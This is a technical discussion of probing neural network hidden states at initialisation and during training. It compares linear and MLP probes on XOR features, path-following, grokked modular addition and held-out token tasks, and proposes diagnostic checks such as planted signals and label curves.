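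The signal grows if many dimensions carry copies of a and b, because their random weights add up. A simulation in the comments fits this. It passed vectors of random +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, and the XOR of two features became linearly readable only when the input contained many copies of each. Random layers can therefore make an XOR partly linear and raise the linear probe's floor as well, by an amount that depends on how prominent the two features are.

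### A property that takes several steps

At step 0, neither linear nor MLP probes can decode certain properties. On the randomly initialised copy of Othello-GPT, for example, an MLP probe was barely more accurate than a linear one, because working out which discs had flipped took more computation than the MLP probe could learn from its labels.

*Inside the Loop* reports that linear probes on an untrained network scored almost exactly at chance on a permutation task. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network has to follow them for a given number of hops. The network's initialisation explains the chance score more simply than the number of hops does. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the output weights of every attention and MLP sublayer start at zero. Before training, each layer therefore adds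 nothing to the hidden state, so the blurring effect of random attention plays no part. The probe reads the hidden state at the space just before the answer, where it is identical for every prompt, so no probe of any kind could beat chance.

Ordinary 32-layer transformers trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 failed to learn the task, answering only 7% to 17% of four-hop questions correctly. A linear probe could clearly read at most the first node on the path, and only from layer 27 onwards. A network can therefore train for many steps without making the later nodes linearly readable. At a lower learning rate, the same architecture usually solved the task, and when it did, the probes could read every node on the path.

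*Inside the Loop* has no MLP probes, but an MLP probe would probably not have found the later nodes in the failed networks either. There are about 1.3 trillion possible cycles of 16 nodes, so a probe can't memorise them. Using the 20,000 labelled questions that trained each linear probe, it would have to learn to follow links. The networks trained on 12 million prompts with five questions each, and none with eight or fewer successive layers learned all path lengths up to 15. An MLP probe might still have some success at four hops, which are easier than fifteen, but with only one or two hidden layers it would be at a serious disadvantage.

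A second example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then fitted new linear probes to the hidden states of the training pairs and tested them on the other pairs. The table gives the range over five training runs.

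| State of the network | Held-out probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.04–0.23% |
| Memorisation of the training pairs | 0.02–1.12% |
| Correct answers on new pairs | 99.40–100% |
| After a later collapse in the network's own accuracy | 98.20–100% |

Chance is 1/113, or 0.88%. Between the first two rows, training changed the network enough for it to memorise thousands of sums, yet the probes still scored close to chance. In the last row, the network's answers failed but the hidden states still carried the sums. Janati and colleagues traced these failures to sudden updates of the readout. In four other runs, with a normalisation step added, probe accuracy after a collapse ranged from 2.65% to 93.82%, so the information doesn't always survive.

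The scores at initialisation are below chance, probably because, for a fixed first number, every second number gives a different sum. If 5 + 9 is in the training set, no held-out pair that starts with 5 has the answer 14. A probe that learns to associate 5 with the sums of its training pairs will therefore favour answers that cannot be right for the held-out pairs. A later score of 0.88% would look like no change if compared with chance, although it would be several times the score at initialisation.

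Janati and colleagues fitted only linear probes. An MLP probe on the initial hidden states would face much the same problem as the network, since it would have to learn modular addition from the same roughly 3,831 pairs. The networks needed a median of 5,400 steps with the Muon optimiser and 8,300 with AdamW before they could answer new pairs. An MLP probe stopped as soon as it fitted its labels would probably score near the floor. With much longer training and a suitable penalty on large weights, the probe might grok the task by itself. Its score at step 0 would then jump to nearly 100% with no change in the network, leaving almost no room for a gain. The floor therefore depends on how long the probe is trained, so that length has to be the same at every checkpoint.

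### A probe that fails

An MLP probe can also score near chance on hidden states that contain the answer. Nadaf's probes had to predict the first token of an answer, for tasks such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the ten with the highest scores. By this measure, 591 probes reached at least 95% on their training data. On inputs they had not seen, 165 of these scored at least 50% and the other 426 scored below 10%. This leaves little doubt that fitting the training data was a poor guide to held-out accuracy.

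For several tasks, missing information cannot explain the collapse. Nadaf also applied the logit lens, which feeds a hidden state from any layer directly into the model's readout. The table shows each method's best-layer score on the base version of Gemma 2 9B. The control probe is an MLP trained on shuffled labels.

| Task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 93.3% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
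| Plural of a noun | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Past tense of a verb | 66.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Category of a thing | 55.8% | 93.4% | 19.9% |
| First letter of a word | 10.5% | 86.0% | 39.7% |

The MLP probe failed on tasks where nearly every input has its own answer but succeeded on tasks where many inputs share an answer, probably because of how Nadaf split the data. Nadaf held out a fifth of the inputs, along with all their phrasings. If France is among them, "Paris" never appears as a training label. The probe has separate output weights for "Paris", and training only pushes that answer's score down, so the probe cannot predict the capital of France, however clearly the hidden state encodes it. A linear probe with the same output layer would have the same problem. The probes were also very large for the amount of data. On Llama 3.1 8B, each had about 135 million weights, and the capitals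 task supplied fewer than 600 training examples.

These models were fully trained, so the collapse shows one way a probe can fail but is not evidence of how early checkpoints behave. Still, a probe that cannot predict held-out answers would score near zero at every checkpoint, and readers could mistake the flat curve for evidence that the network learned nothing.

Even with a sound split, an MLP probe may not learn a combination such as an XOR. Its hidden units start with random weights, so the estimate for random ReLU units applies to them too. In a hidden state of 4,096 equally variable dimensions, the initial signal for a XOR b is about one-eightieth of the signal for a alone. A probe trained only briefly will therefore learn properties with their own direction first and may score at chance on the XOR. With few labels, it can also memorise its training examples from the thousands of irrelevant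 dimensions before it finds a and b. The MLP's 100% at step 0 in the worked example assumes that the two facts stand out in the hidden state and that there are enough labels to find them.

Feature scale matters more for combinations of properties than for single properties. If a and b shift the hidden state by a tenth as much as before while everything else stays the same, the signal for a falls to a tenth, but the signal for the product ab falls to a hundredth. Training changes the size of hidden states, as Reblitz-Richardson's noise tests on OLMo showed, so a fixed learning rate and weight penalty may suit an MLP probe at one checkpoint and not at another. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance removes the overall difference in size, but it doesn't help much if a weak feature is spread over many dimensions that mostly carry something else.

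Since an MLP can imitate a linear probe, a lower score from the MLP usually indicates a problem with its training. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), MLP probes did no better than linear ones at sorting language models' failures on medical tasks into three classes. The linear probes were about 51% accurate. Another nonlinear method, a support vector machine, raised the AUC for predicting correct answers from 0.720 to 0.734. The paper concludes that linear probes already capture nearly all the signal. This is plausible, but without the MLPs' training accuracy we can't rule out overfitting.

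### Checks that separate the causes

The most basic check is to fit the MLP probe at step 0, with the same settings and labels as at later checkpoints. Comparing an MLP probe on a trained network with a linear probe on an untrained one attributes the probe's own computation to training. In the XOR series, that comparison would show a gain of 50 points at step 10,000, even though the MLP probe could already reach the same accuracy at step 0.

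If the step-0 score is high, the researcher can train the same MLP on the raw input, such as vectors that mark the token at each position. An MLP given a and b as input can learn their XOR without the probed network. When the raw-input score matches the score at an early checkpoint, the checkpoint's score is not evidence that the network has computed anything. A lower raw-input score is harder to interpret, because the random network may only be putting the input in a form that is easier for the MLP to use.

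If the step-0 score is near chance, the next thing to check is the probe's training accuracy. If it is low, the probe has not fitted its labels and may need more updates, a different learning rate or rescaled inputs. If it is high but accuracy on new data is at chance, the probe has memorised the training labels. We would expect this when the property takes too many steps to compute, but also when there are too few labels or the split has removed the right answers from training, so training accuracy alone can't identify the cause.

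A planted signal can. The researcher gives every example two random bits a and b, picks two random directions u and v of length 1, and changes each hidden state h to

h + ε(a u + b v),

where ε sets the strength. The same kind of probe, with the same number of labels, then has to predict a XOR b on held-out examples. If it cannot do so even at a generous ε, its chance score on the real property is uninformative. If it can, the settings are adequate for a combination of two features of that strength. They may still be inadequate for something like a four-hop path, so passing the test makes a failed probe less likely without excluding it.

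Plotting accuracy against the number of labels helps interpret both high and low floors. When the floor is high, the step-0 curve and the later curve end at about the same score, but the later one may reach it with far fewer labels, as in Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech experiment. A low curve still rising at the largest number of labels suggests the probe lacks data. A flat one is consistent with a property that takes several steps to compute, although the curve might turn upwards beyond the range tested. In Janati and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with AdamW on 30% of the pairs learned to add, while one trained on 20% did not within the training steps allowed.

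The table lists the results to expect in each case.

| Check | High floor | Several steps of computation | Failed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP probe at step 0 | Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Same MLP on the raw input | Often equally high | Near chance | Near chance if the fault is in the labels or settings |
| Training accuracy | High | High if the probe memorises | Low if underfitted, high if overfitted |
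| Planted XOR | Found | Found | Often missed |
| More labels | Same final score, reached sooner at later checkpoints | Little change | Score rises if labels were the problem |

The planted XOR does not reveal Nadaf's problem, because both of its labels, true and false, occur in training. To find that problem, the researcher has to count how many held-out answers also appear among the training labels. A held-out score well below chance is another warning sign. In Marks's experiments, some probes trained to tell whether a statement was true scored below 50%, and the discussion attributed this to the small dataset. If five of ten statements about India are true and most of those five are in the training set, most of the held-out statements are false. A probe that has learned to label statements about India "true" will then usually be wrong.
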